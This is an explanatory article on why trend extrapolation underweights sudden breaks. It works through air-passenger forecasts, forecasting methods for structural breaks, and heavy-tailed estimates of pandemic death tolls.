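# Why Trend Extrapolation Underweights Sudden Breaks and Catastrophes

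## What trend extrapolation assumes

Trend extrapolation forecasts a series, such as a country's population, the price of a computer chip or the number of airline passengers, by fitting a curve to its past values and extending the curve into the future. The method needs little information beyond those past values. It assumes that the process that produced them will continue to produce future ones. Extended trends often forecast well, sometimes better than more elaborate methods. The usual criticism is that they give too little weight to sudden breaks such as wars, pandemics and financial crises. Whether that criticism is fair depends a good deal on what "too little weight" means.

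The world's airlines carried more passengers every year from 2011 to 2019, with annual growth between 3.4 and 7.2 percent, according to *Presentation of 2020 Air Transport Statistical Results* by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. In December 2019 the airlines' trade association, IATA (2019), forecast 4.72 billion passengers for 2020, a rise of 4 percent. Then governments closed their borders because of Covid-19, and passenger numbers fell to 1.8 billion that year, the largest drop since global records began around 1950, according to IATA (2021).

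### Fitting the line

The simplest trend model for a growing quantity is a straight line through its logarithm:

log y = a + bt + error

Here y is the number of passengers, t is the year, a sets the height of the line and b sets its steepness. Taking the logarithm turns steady percentage growth, which curves upward, into a straight line. The error is the difference between the actual value of log y and the line in a given year.

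Least squares, the standard way of fitting, picks the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the data. For the nine years of ICAO figures, we count t from the middle year, 2015, so that it runs from −4 to 4, and measure passengers in billions. Then a is the average of the nine natural logs, 1.278. To find b, we multiply each log by its t, add up the products (3.522) and divide by the sum of the squared t values (60). The result is 0.0587, or growth of about 6.0 percent a year.

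| Year | Passengers (billions) | Fitted line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2.88 | 2.84 | +1.6% |
| 2012 | 3.02 | 3.01 | +0.2% |
| 2013 | 3.15 | 3.19 | −1.3% |
| 2014 | 3.33 | 3.38 | −1.6% |
| 2015 | 3.57 | 3.59 | −0.5% |
| 2016 | 3.81 | 3.81 | +0.1% |
| 2017 | 4.08 | 4.04 | +1.1% |
| 2018 | 4.35 | 4.28 | +1.5% |
| 2019 | 4.49 | 4.54 | −1.0% |
| 2020 | 1.79 | 4.81 (forecast) | −63% |

The line fits very well. Every year is within 1.6 percent of it, and the typical gap, s, is 0.0128 in logs, or about 1.3 percent.

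A forecaster then wants a prediction interval, a range that should contain the new value with a stated probability, usually 95 percent. In logs it is

forecast ± k × s × √(1 + 1/n + d²/S)

where n is the number of data points, d is the distance of the forecast year from the middle year, S is the sum of squared distances (the same 60), and k is a multiplier from statistical tables, 2.365 for a line through nine points. The derivation in Carnegie Mellon University's *Predictive Inference for the Simple Linear Model* (2015) explains the square root as a sum of two kinds of uncertainty. The 1 stands for ordinary noise around the line. The other two terms stand for doubt about where the line itself lies, and they grow as the forecast moves away from the data. More data shrinks the doubt about the line and leaves the noise where it was.

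For 2020, d is 5 and the square root is 1.236. Multiplying that by s gives a standard error of 0.0158, and multiplying the standard error by k gives a margin of 0.037 on either side of the line. The line reaches 1.571 in logs, so the interval runs from 1.534 to 1.609, or 4.64 to 5.00 billion passengers. IATA's forecast falls well inside it.

The actual figure was about 63 standard errors below the trend line. If all the model's assumptions were true, a shortfall that large would occur roughly once in 30 billion tries, so it is better read as evidence against the model than as bad luck.

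### Four assumptions inside the interval

The formula gives a 95 percent interval only if four things hold.

1. The parameters stay constant, so that the a and b of 2011 to 2019 still apply in 2020. A set of course slides from the University of New Mexico has a curt note beside the linear trend: "Strong assumption that trend will continue."
2. New errors resemble the old ones. They have the same spread and the same bell shape, and each is independent of the last. The table already gives some reason for doubt here, since the gaps come in streaks of plus and minus, though nine points are too few to settle it.
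3. The sample contains disturbances in about their usual proportion. The 1.3 percent is a fair measure of noise only if those nine years had their normal share of bad ones, and they had none: the window opens after the financial crisis of 2008 and closes before the pandemic. A longer window would have helped less than one might hope, because the record back to 1950 holds no fall as large as that of 2020.
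4. Nothing interrupts the series. Airlines go on flying, and somebody goes on counting the same thing in the same way.

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates a series. A level shift changes a, moving the series abruptly to a new level, and every later forecast misses by about the same proportion. A slope change alters b, the rate of growth, and the forecasts miss by more each year. A catastrophe produces an error larger than any in the sample, and the worst catastrophes can end the series.

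Air travel after 2020 looks like a level shift. IATA's *Industry Statistics*, which count slightly more passengers than ICAO does, show 4.56 billion in 2019 and 4.43 billion in 2023. Antoine Fafard's *Data: Air Passenger Numbers To Exceed 5.2 Billion In 2026* gives IATA's estimate for 2025 as nearly 5 billion. Extending the earlier trend of 6 percent annual growth to 2025 gives about 6.5 billion, with an interval from 6.1 to 6.8 billion. Even 4 percent annual growth from the 2019 level would have given about 5.8 billion. It is harder to tell whether the slope also changed, since growth had already slowed to 3.4 percent in 2019.

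The econometricians David Hendry and Grayham Mizon distinguish three kinds of unpredictability, which help describe what the formula can and cannot handle. Intrinsic unpredictability is the ordinary randomness of a process whose probabilities are known. With instance unpredictability, the probabilities are still known, but one possible outcome is very far from the rest, and nobody can tell when it will occur. Extrinsic unpredictability arises when the distribution itself shifts without warning. The Oxford Martin School illustrates these with dice. Three sixes in a row should come up once in 216 attempts, and ten in a row once in about 60 million, which is rare but bound to happen somewhere if enough people play. Neither figure applies if a cheat has hidden a magnet under the table.

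The prediction interval for air travel covers ordinary variation, but not rare events or changes in the underlying process. The collapse of 2020 arguably involved both, since pandemics recur and one was always possible, while the lower level of traffic since then reflects a change in the process.

### Median, mean and hazard rate

A forecast given as a single number is usually a median or a mean, and a rare disaster affects the two very differently. The outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the median, while the mean is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. When a forecaster fits a trend line to logarithms and converts it back to the original units, the result is the median. According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, this is generally not the mean, although the two are almost equal when errors are as small as 1.3 percent.

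A rare event can lower the mean of a forecast much more than the median. Suppose, for illustration, that each year carries a 2 percent chance of something that leaves passenger numbers 60 percent below the trend line. Adding that chance to the 2020 forecast of 4.81 billion passengers lowers the median by about 2 million and the mean by about 58 million. Some kinds of disaster vary so widely in size that the few largest events account for most of the average.

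The 2 percent in this example is a hazard rate: the probability per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Small hazard rates add up over time. At 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one event is about 18 percent over ten years, and it passes one half in the thirty-fifth year. Until then the likeliest future is still the one with no event in it, which is why a forecast of the most likely path can leave the disaster out and be correct on its own terms. (People who study disasters use "hazard" for the harmful thing itself. When someone is shot, the hazard is the bullet, in the example that Nathaniel Cooke gives in a guide to the field.)

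### Three meanings of "underweights"

Someone who says that trend forecasts underweight sudden breaks may mean that the central path is biased, so that it errs in the same direction on average. One bad year cannot show this, because an unbiased forecast also has bad years, but a run of bad years can. A forecaster who kept extending the 2011–2019 line would have been far too high in every year since 2020. A subtler criticism is that a trend line can be a good median but too high as a mean. In the illustration above, an airline insurer who reads the line as a mean starts with a figure 58 million passengers too high.

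Another complaint is that prediction intervals are too narrow. Even without a catastrophe, too few outcomes fall inside them. In R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), the statistician Rob Hyndman reports that 95 percent intervals may contain only 71 to 87 percent of outcomes when they come from exponential smoothing, a common family of methods that gives recent data more weight. The usual formulas leave out part of the uncertainty, including whether the process that generated the past data will continue. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a discussion paper from Australia's central bank, also lists changes in the economic system during the forecast period first among the sources of error.

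The formula for a prediction interval can leave out most of a forecast's uncertainty. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) gives an example from the statistician David Draper, who assessed ten economic models that forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. The models disagreed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that only about 20 percent of the total uncertainty was the kind that remains after a forecaster has settled on one model, which is normally the only kind an interval includes. Chatfield gives other reasons why intervals are too narrow, including errors with heavier tails than the bell curve and sudden changes in the underlying model, such as those that followed the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf war. He concedes, however, that a realistic 95 percent interval may be so wide that it has little practical use except to show how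 uncertain the future is.

Even a correctly calculated 95 percent interval can miss a catastrophe, because it leaves out 2.5 percent of the probability at each end. Adding the illustrative 2 percent event to the air travel forecast moves the lower limit for 2020 only from 4.64 billion to about 4.56 billion, because the whole event fits inside the excluded 2.5 percent. If the event's chance is 3 percent, the lower limit drops to around 1.9 billion. A forecaster and a critic who differ by one percentage point on the risk of a pandemic could therefore publish very different intervals without either making an arithmetic error.

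Finally, forecasters may leave the event out of the question they ask. IATA's forecast of December 2019 discussed economic growth, trade tensions, fuel prices, labour costs and the return of the grounded Boeing 737 MAX, but not a pandemic. In effect it was a conditional forecast, one that holds only if a stated condition is met, but nobody had stated the condition. If IATA had written "4.72 billion, if no pandemic closes the borders", the events of 2020 would not have made the forecast wrong, though anyone who borrowed money or ordered aircraft based on it without asking how likely the condition was would still have been at fault.

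Statistical corrections to the trend line don't fix this kind of omission. Airlines faced another example in 2026, when global passenger traffic in April was 3.4 percent lower than a year earlier, the first such fall since the recovery from the pandemic. IATA's *Air Passenger Market Analysis April 2026* (2026) attributes the continuing disruption to the Iran war. IATA cut its forecast of the industry's 2026 profit from 41 billion dollars to 23 billion in *Middle East Disruptions, High Fuel Prices Halve Airline Industry Profitability*.

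## Structural breaks and repeated forecast errors

A forecaster who still used the 2011–2019 trend line for air travel in 2025 was ignoring five years of errors in the same direction. Professional forecasters make this mistake too. In *Can Economists Forecast the Future?*, Castle and Hendry show that productivity forecasts by the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, and core inflation forecasts by the European Central Bank kept missing in one direction long after the data had shifted. They call charts of such forecasts hedgehog graphs, because the successive forecasts stick out from the line of actual values like spines.

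### Why a shift in the average does most of the damage

Hendry and two other econometricians, Michael Clements and Jennifer Castle, have developed an account of why this happens. In *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) assume that every model is wrong in many ways and that economies sometimes shift abruptly. The traditional theory of economic forecasting assumes that the model represents the economy well and that the economy's structure will hardly change, so the model that fits the past best should also forecast best. Under the paper's assumptions, the best-fitting model may forecast badly, but some of its faults matter far more than others.

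Suppose that a quantity y follows

y = m + b(z − z̄) + error

where m is the long-run average of y, z is something that influences y, z̄ is the average of z, and b is the strength of the influence. A forecaster who has never heard of z will leave it out. Because z − z̄ averages zero, the omission makes individual forecasts less accurate without pushing them up or down. It also made the model fit the past less well, so the forecaster already has a fair idea of how large the errors will be. If b changes while z keeps its old average, the forecasts usually become noisier, but they stay centred on the right value.

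A change in m is much worse, because every forecast then misses by the full amount of the change, in the same direction, until somebody updates m. This happens even if the model described the past perfectly. Hendry and his co-authors call such a change a location shift. The term covers both level shifts and slope changes, since a slope change is a jump in the average growth rate.

The algebra shows which changes bias a forecast, but not how often they happen. Castle and colleagues searched British GDP growth since the 1950s for abrupt changes in its average and found many, a good number of which coincide with policy changes that nobody had expected. This kind of search tends to treat gradual changes as abrupt ones, so the count is probably less reliable than the general impression that average growth doesn't stay the same for long.

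### A worked example

Suppose a series has a mean of 2 and moves halfway back to it each period. The right forecast is 2 + 0.5 × (y − 2), where y is the latest value. Then the mean moves to 5, and the forecaster doesn't notice. The table leaves out random noise, and its last two columns show a remedy, differencing.

| Period | Actual y | Forecast with old mean | Error | Differenced forecast | Error |
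|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 4.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.625 | 3.125 | 1.5 | 4.625 | 0 |
| Much later | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 0 |

The old model errs by 1.5 in every period. Even after y has settled at 5, the model forecasts a move halfway back to 2, which gives 3.5. Forecasts further ahead are worse. From y = 5, the model gives 2.75 for two periods ahead, 2.375 for three, and 2 at long horizons, an error of 3.

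Most common forecasting models have a fixed average or path of this kind, and their forecasts return to it. The trend line for air travel is an extreme case because its forecast returns fully to the old path in a single period.

### Differencing and intercept correction

To difference the model, the forecaster writes its formula for two successive periods and subtracts the earlier from the later. The mean cancels out, leaving a rule that the next change will be half of the last one, so the forecast is the latest value plus half of the latest change. The differenced model misses the shift itself by 1.5, as the old model does, but its forecast for period 2 is 3.5 + 0.75 = 4.25, which is exactly right.

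In intercept correction, the forecaster keeps the old model and adds its latest error to the next forecast. In period 2 this gives 2.75 + 1.5, which is again 4.25. Intercept correction looks cruder, but Castle and colleagues show that the two methods are algebraically the same. Practical forecasters used such corrections for decades without much theory behind them. According to Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, some economists called them "con adjustments". Hendry once criticised a colleague at the US Federal Reserve for using them, arguing that a good model shouldn't need any. He changed his mind after advising a British parliamentary committee on economic forecasting in 1991.

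Both methods make forecasts noisier. Suppose each period also has random noise with standard deviation s. If the mean has not moved, the old model's error is only the next period's noise. The corrected forecast also carries over the last period's noise, which makes its typical error √2 times as large, or 41 percent larger. At long horizons the typical error doubles. After the shift, the corrected forecast has the smaller mean squared error only if s is below 1.5, that is, if the repeated error is larger than the ordinary noise.

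### Rolling windows

A compromise is to re-estimate the mean from only the most recent data. In the example, this means adding the average of the last few errors to the forecast instead of only the last one.

| Method | Extra error if no break has occurred | Errors after the shift, noise aside |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old mean | None | 1.5 every period |
| Window of 20 periods | 2.5% | 1.5, shrinking to 0 over 20 periods |
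| Window of 4 periods | 12% | 1.5, 1.125, 0.75, 0.375, then 0 |
| Differencing, or adding the last error | 41% | 1.5, then 0 |

Ideally, the estimation window would start at the date of the break, but that date is often hard to establish. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews several ways of constructing a confidence interval for it. The method whose intervals most reliably contain the true date can produce very wide intervals, which in some common types of model may span the whole sample even when the break is very large.

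A fast correction also treats every surprise as permanent. A forecaster who added 6 percent a year to the 4.43 billion air passengers of 2023 would have forecast 4.98 billion for 2025, very close to IATA's estimate. The same rule applied to the 1.8 billion of 2020 would have given about 2.1 billion for 2023, less than half the actual number. Most of the fall in 2020 was temporary, but some of it lasted. A forecaster cannot tell from a single new data point whether a change is lasting, temporary, or an error in the data.

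### Detecting a change of trend

Castle and colleagues (2026) try to settle that question with the next one or two errors. After one surprisingly large error, the forecaster adds an impulse indicator, a variable that equals 1 in that month and 0 in every other. It absorbs the error and leaves the old trend in place. The next forecast will be fine if the surprise was a fluke, but if the trend has changed, it will miss in the same direction, usually by more. The forecaster then adds a second indicator for that miss, tests whether a step or a new slope can replace the two indicators, and extends whichever does so best.

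In the simulations, each with 80 observations before the break, a slope change four times as large as the noise triggered the first indicator more than 90 percent of the time. A change twice as large as the noise did so by the second observation. Without a break, false alarms occurred about 1 percent of the time, as the strictness of the test implies. A false alarm can cause large forecast errors because the effect of a mistaken slope grows with each period. If a forecaster mistakes a chance error of 1 for a new slope, the next forecast moves by 2 and the one after by 3. In the simulations, adding an unneeded slope reduced forecast accuracy most after one observation and still reduced it after four, though the paper describes the effect as small.

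They then applied the method to British consumer prices, which in early 2021 were on a trend of 0.85 percent a year. Annual inflation passed 9 percent in late 2022. The method detected four changes of trend between 2021 and 2023 and made seven large errors. A trend chosen in May 2022 followed prices for the next 16 months, through the peak of inflation and part of its decline, with a typical error of about half a percent. At each step the method used only data up to that month, but they designed the exercise after the fact. Two of the three upward trends they chose flatten out over time, which may have helped when inflation was about to slow.

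### Two series in one recession

The 2008 financial crisis offers a test of whether the benefits of these corrections outweigh their drawbacks. In the 2016 overview, Castle and colleagues forecast British GDP growth one quarter ahead and unemployment one year ahead, with and without a correction. The figures below are typical errors (root mean squares) in percentage points.

| Series and model | As fitted | Corrected |
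|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2008–2011, from its own past | 1.65 | 0.98 |
| GDP growth, adding inflation and interest rates | 2.04 | 1.14 |
| Unemployment, 2009–2014, two-variable model | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Unemployment, same model with past breaks marked | 0.79 | 1.13 |

Correction reduced the GDP errors by 40 percent or more, but raised the unemployment errors by 22 and 43 percent. The larger increase is close to the 41 percent in the worked example. GDP fell by about 6 percent, which would normally have raised unemployment sharply, but unemployment rose only from 5.5 to 8 percent. The authors see no clear level shift in the unemployment series. In 1944–1949 and 1975–1980, when the level of unemployment did shift, the robust methods were more accurate.

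The theory predicts this pattern, though 14 quarters and six years are small samples. In early 2009, a forecaster would have found little in the data to show that one series needed correcting and the other did not. Castle and Hendry compare robust forecasts to insurance, which seems right, since using them means accepting some loss of accuracy in years without a break.

### A controlled experiment

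Real recessions don't come with a control group. Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026), in *SynForecast*, made one. They work at Nixtla, a company that develops forecasting software, and they built a tool that generates artificial data. In one experiment they produced 300 monthly series of 144 observations each, and then the same series again with a single level shift of three standard deviations. They repeated this five times. Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions:

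- Seasonal Naive repeats the value from the same month of the last observed year.
- AutoETS fits exponential smoothing to the whole history and chooses the form of the model automatically.
- NHITS is a neural network, which in this experiment saw only the latest 18 months.

The table shows how much the shift added to each method's average error. A value of 1 is roughly the error of a seasonal naive forecast on the undisturbed past data. Without a shift, the three methods had errors of 1.01, 0.81 and 0.72.

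| When the shift occurred | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 months before the forecast | 0.00 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| 18 months before | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.33 |
| 6 months before | +1.14 | +0.15 | +1.39 |
| 1 month before | +1.62 | +1.44 | +1.90 |
| 6 months into the forecast | +1.14 | +1.28 | +1.33 |

The number of forecast values at the wrong level explains the Seasonal Naive column. The method repeats the last 12 months of data. When the shift comes six months before the forecast, six of those months are at the old level. An 18-month forecast uses them twice, so 12 of its 18 values are wrong. A shift six months into the forecast also makes 12 values wrong, and the added error is the same. A shift one month before the forecast makes 17 values wrong, and the added error is larger by almost exactly the ratio of 17 to 12.

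AutoETS recovers fastest from a break. Six months of new data remove most of the added error, although old breaks that remain in its history still make its forecasts slightly worse. Old breaks have almost no effect on NHITS, but any break within its window greatly increases its error. The NHITS figure for 18 months is very uncertain. Every method has large errors when a shift happens after the forecast begins, and one month of new data hardly reduces them. The shifts in this experiment were clean, permanent and large, so AutoETS might recover more slowly from real ones.

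### Intervals during a break

A break affects a forecast's stated uncertainty as well as its centre. In *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*, Katz (2026) measured this effect using data from Airbnb, where Katz works. The data show the share of bookings made at each lead time, in monthly steps from less than one month to nine months or more. In March 2020 these shares moved sharply towards late booking. Katz forecast the shares for four world regions from July 2020 to January 2021 and counted how often 80 percent intervals contained the actual values.

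| Months ahead | No break in the model | Sudden step in March 2020 | Gradual shift from March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.6% | 66.1% | 79.6% |
| 3 | 39.0% | 57.5% | 75.0% |
| 6 | 43.8% | 56.3% | 75.0% |

When the model had no break, its 80% intervals missed nearly half of the outcomes one month ahead and more than half at longer horizons, instead of the expected fifth. The step model did better, but its intervals were too narrow because it applied the whole shift at once while customers were still changing their habits.

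The gradual model's advantage may not carry over to other breaks. In a second data set, on how long guests stayed, one-month coverage was 66.7, 83.0 and 85.7 percent, so the step model came slightly closer to the target. Long stays had jumped in 2020 and then partly fallen back, a pattern that a one-way gradual shift cannot follow. In both data sets, ignoring the break gave the worst one-month coverage overall. All of these results come from one company during one pandemic. The regions also moved together, so the 28 one-month forecasts in the first data set provide less evidence than 28 independent forecasts would.

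Katz also gave both break models the date of the break, and the first forecast came four months after it. The models' better coverage therefore does not show how well intervals published in February 2020 would have performed.

### What it would take to predict a break

Every remedy so far needs at least one bad error before it can help. Differencing uses the latest change, intercept correction uses the latest error, a rolling window needs new data to replace the old, and a trend indicator needs a surprise to test. None of these inputs contains information about a break before it happens. The 2026 paper accepts this limit and says that its method does not require knowing when the next failure will come.

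Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, list six things that a forecaster would need in order to predict one:

1. The break is predictable in principle, because something causes it in advance.
2. Information about that cause exists.
3. The forecaster has the information in time.
4. The forecasting model includes it.
5. There is a workable way to choose the right model.
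6. The resulting forecast is accurate enough to be useful.

The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami shows that forecasting can be impossible at one stage of a disaster and possible at the next. Nobody had the information to predict the undersea earthquake that caused it. Once the earthquake had happened, forecasters could have used physics to calculate when and where the wave would arrive, but they lacked the necessary warning instruments. The Pacific already had these instruments, but the Indian Ocean got them only after the tsunami.

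Economists are in a weaker position to forecast breaks. Some causes of the financial crisis were visible beforehand, such as subprime lending and high debt. Others, including huge loans that banks kept off their balance sheets, came to light only later. Still others were decisions not yet made, such as letting the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail. The authors admit that they have "no positive and clear-cut economic examples" of a successfully forecast break.

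Forecasting a break may require different information from what explains ordinary movements. Incomes, prices and interest rates explain the ordinary movements in how much money people hold. In 1984 a British law allowed banks to pay interest on accounts that customers could draw on at any time, and the demand for money shifted even at the same incomes and prices. A forecaster could have found that change in the parliamentary record, but not in the economic series. Laws, wars, technology and geology can all cause such breaks, and a trend fitted to past values of a series includes none of them.

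People who trust a forecast of a crisis and act on it may also prevent the crisis, which leaves no evidence that the forecast was right. For example, a driver who has worn brakes replaced avoids the accident that the mechanic predicted, so the driver never sees whether the mechanic was right.

The six conditions apply to a particular break at a particular time. A forecaster who cannot meet them may still have some idea of how often breaks occur, and can use a model that assigns a probability to future breaks without predicting their dates.

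## Pandemics and the problem of averages dominated by rare events

A model that assigns probabilities to breaks requires estimates of how often they happen and how much damage they do. For pandemics, the damage is harder to estimate because a few of them account for most of the recorded deaths. The average death toll in such a record usually underestimates the long-run average, even if every recorded toll is correct.

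### Why a sample average usually comes out too low

The standard model of a heavy-tailed quantity is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible event has size 1, the chance that an event is larger than x is

P(X > x) = x^(−α)

where α is the tail exponent. A smaller α makes very large events more common. The true mean is α/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

With α = 1.2, the true mean is 6, but half of all events are smaller than 1.8 and 88 percent are smaller than the mean. The largest 1 percent of events contribute 46 percent of the total, and a sample of 72 events has an almost even chance of including none of them. The table shows the average a forecaster can expect when the largest event in the sample has its median size.

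| Events in the sample | Typical largest event | Sample average (true mean 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| 72 | 48 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 430 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 136,000 | 5.6 |

The sample average is still unbiased, because over very many samples it averages out at 6. But it does so only because a minority of samples contain an extremely large event. With 72 events, the average typically reaches 6 only if the largest is around 160 or more, which happens about 15 percent of the time. Some of those samples have averages far above 6. A forecaster has only one history to work from, and it probably doesn't include an event that large.

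More data helps very slowly. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, estimate that a Pareto distribution with α of about 1.13 needs 100 trillion observations before its average is as reliable as the average of 30 draws from a bell curve. If α is 1 or less, the average never settles and tends to climb as the sample grows.

### Seventy-two epidemics since 429 BC

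The statistician Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, author of *The Black Swan*, argue in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) that deaths from epidemics behave as if α were below 1. They had already applied the same method to wars. They listed 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to Covid-19, for which they used the April 2020 toll of 133,500 deaths.

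The average death toll on the list is 4.9 million, and the median is 76,000. The Black Death, at 137.5 million, accounts for 39 percent of all the deaths, and adding the Plague of Justinian and the Spanish flu brings the share to 74 percent. Without the Black Death, the average would be 3.0 million.

One of Cirillo and Taleb's checks is the maximum-to-sum ratio, which takes the events in date order and divides the largest toll so far by the total so far. If the true mean is finite, the ratio should shrink towards zero as events accumulate. It is 65 percent just after the Black Death, the eleventh event, and still 39 percent at the end. They take this as a sign of an infinite mean.

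The mean can't really be infinite, because no disease can kill more people than there are. They therefore transform each toll y before fitting anything:

z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

The transformation uses the world population, H = 7.7 billion, and the smallest toll considered, L, to convert each death toll into a value z. The Black Death's toll changes little, from 137.5 to 138.7 million. A toll of 1 billion becomes 1.07 billion, a toll of 7 billion becomes 18.5 billion, and a toll equal to the whole population becomes infinite. Researchers can then fit z with a distribution that has no upper limit and convert the results back to death tolls, none of which can exceed the world population.

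The fitting method is called peaks over threshold. The analyst discards every event below a high threshold u and models only the excesses above it. For a large class of distributions, those excesses approximately follow one formula, the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(Z > z, given Z > u) = (1 + ξ(z − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets the heaviness of the tail, with α = 1/ξ. Cirillo and Taleb chose a threshold of 200,000 deaths, which leaves 25 epidemics. They estimated β at about 1.17 million and ξ at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, so α is about 0.62. The fitted curve matches the 25 events well:

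| Death toll | Share of the 25 events | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 million | 20% | 19% |
| Over 100 million | 4% | 5% |
| Over 1 billion | 0% | 1.1% |

From this fit they calculate a "shadow mean", an average that includes events too rare to have appeared yet. For epidemics above the threshold, the shadow mean is 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million for the epidemics that actually occurred. Across all 72 events, including the unseen ones raises the average from 4.9 million to 7 million.

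The gap may be larger than that. The 20.1 million figure seems to come from a scale parameter that Cirillo and Taleb had already reduced to describe all 72 events. Using β itself in the formula gives an average of about 57 million above the threshold and about 20 million overall. Either way, around 70 percent of the shadow mean comes from epidemics that kill more than a billion people, which have never happened.

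### How far the estimate can be trusted

Twenty-five events are few for a calculation that depends so heavily on the part of the curve beyond the data. With β fixed, lowering ξ by one standard error cuts the average from 57 million to about 14 million, while raising it by the same amount increases the average to nearly 150 million. A 95 percent interval for ξ runs from about 0.6 to 2.6, which includes values that give a finite mean. Cirillo and Taleb concede that more data could make the mean finite, but point out that the variance would still be infinite and the sample average unreliable.

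The death tolls are also poor data, and many come from Wikipedia's list of epidemics. To test how much this matters, Cirillo and Taleb made 10,000 copies of the data in which each toll varied at random by up to 20 percent. ξ was above 1 in every copy, and it stayed above 1 when they repeatedly removed one to seven events at random.

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, objects that removing events cannot correct for events that were never on the list. The list contains only the Black Death between 735 and 1485, but eleven events since 2008. A single history of epidemics in Spain yielded ten more with over 10,000 deaths each. However, Corral's own reanalysis gives some reassurance, because restricting the data to the 50 epidemics from 1485 to 2000, which leaves out the Black Death, hardly changes the estimate of α.

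The choice of threshold is a more serious problem. If the tail follows a power law, as the Pareto distribution does, α should stay about the same as the threshold rises. Corral gets 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths, 0.45 above 360,000, and more than 1 at the highest thresholds. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, would produce this drift, and it always has a finite mean. Corral's simulated log-normal samples of 72 events reproduced both the drift in α and the persistently high maximum-to-sum ratio. In a statistical test, the log-normal did not fit significantly better than the power law for the 21 largest epidemics, but it did when more events were included.

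Corral then estimated the expected total death toll of an epidemic that had already killed a million people, as Covid-19 had by then. Averaging the 18 past epidemics of that size gives 21 million. The log-normal gives 109 million, and a power law with α below 1 gives infinity. The case for an infinite mean looks weak, but the historical average may be too low even if the mean is finite, since the log-normal estimate is about five times as high.

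Theory offers some support for the power law. In a simple model of contagion, each infected person infects R others on average. If R is below 1, outbreaks stay small, and if it is above 1, they can grow without limit. At exactly 1, their sizes follow a power law with α = 1/2. Efforts to contain a large epidemic could push R down towards 1. Corral finds this plausible but calls the model highly idealized.

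### Adding a rate of occurrence

A list of 72 famous epidemics shows how bad a large one might be but is a poor guide to how often one begins. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) estimate both in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. They compiled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with known death tolls for 182. They define intensity as deaths per year divided by world population. Intensity has no fixed upper limit, so they need no transformation. The generalized Pareto distribution again fits well, with ξ = 1.40, or α of about 0.71.

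They keep this distribution fixed and let the number of epidemics vary over time. If P is the chance that one epidemic stays below a given intensity, the chance that all n epidemics in a year do so is P^n. They average this over the yearly counts from 2000 to 2019 to get the present risk. The rate has varied ninefold, from about 0.4 to 3.6 epidemics a year, according to a conference abstract by Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021). An epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu would recur every 181 years on average at the rate around 1918, and every 880 years or nearly so at the recent rate.

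News reports about this work spread the estimate that a person has about a 38 percent chance of experiencing a pandemic like Covid-19 in their lifetime. After *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), the article puts the chance at 17 percent and the average interval between such pandemics at 523 years, up from 209. The summary box on its first page still gives 38 percent.

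Both percentages for a pandemic "like Covid-19" refer to one eight times as intense as the recorded pandemic, on the assumption that lockdowns and other measures prevented seven eighths of the deaths. For the intensity recorded by mid-2021, about 2.5 million deaths a year, the corrected interval is 129 years, which implies a 54 percent chance over a 100-year lifetime. The recorded death count is also too low. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* cites a World Health Organization estimate of about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or roughly 7.5 million a year, which puts the real pandemic between the two cases.

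| | Cirillo and Taleb | Marani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 429 BC to 2020 | 1600 to 1945 for size, 2000 to 2019 for current rate |
| Epidemics used to fit the tail | 25 | 151 |
| Measure | Total deaths | Deaths per year, relative to population |
| ξ | 1.62 | 1.40 |
| Estimates a yearly probability | No | Yes |

Adding a hazard rate to a trend requires the second design. But the longer record includes the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian, which a record starting in 1600 misses. Total deaths also capture slow epidemics such as HIV/AIDS, which has a low intensity because its roughly 30 million deaths were spread over decades. The similar values of ξ are encouraging, but the two data sets share many of their largest events, so they don't independently confirm each other.

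### Medicine and the modern record

Marani and colleagues end their data at 1945 because they want epidemics that ran their course without vaccines or effective treatments. Their estimates therefore combine the severity of those older epidemics with the present rate of new outbreaks. Cirillo and Taleb pool sixth-century plague with twentieth-century influenza. If medicine has made large epidemics less likely to become enormous, both methods overstate the danger today.

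In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis and the statisticians Cripps and Tanner argue that acting on extreme value theory alone would have made sense during the Antonine plague, or even in 1890. Scientists can now identify a pathogen, measure how lethal it is and find out who is most at risk, so they think extreme forecasts should give way as that evidence arrives.

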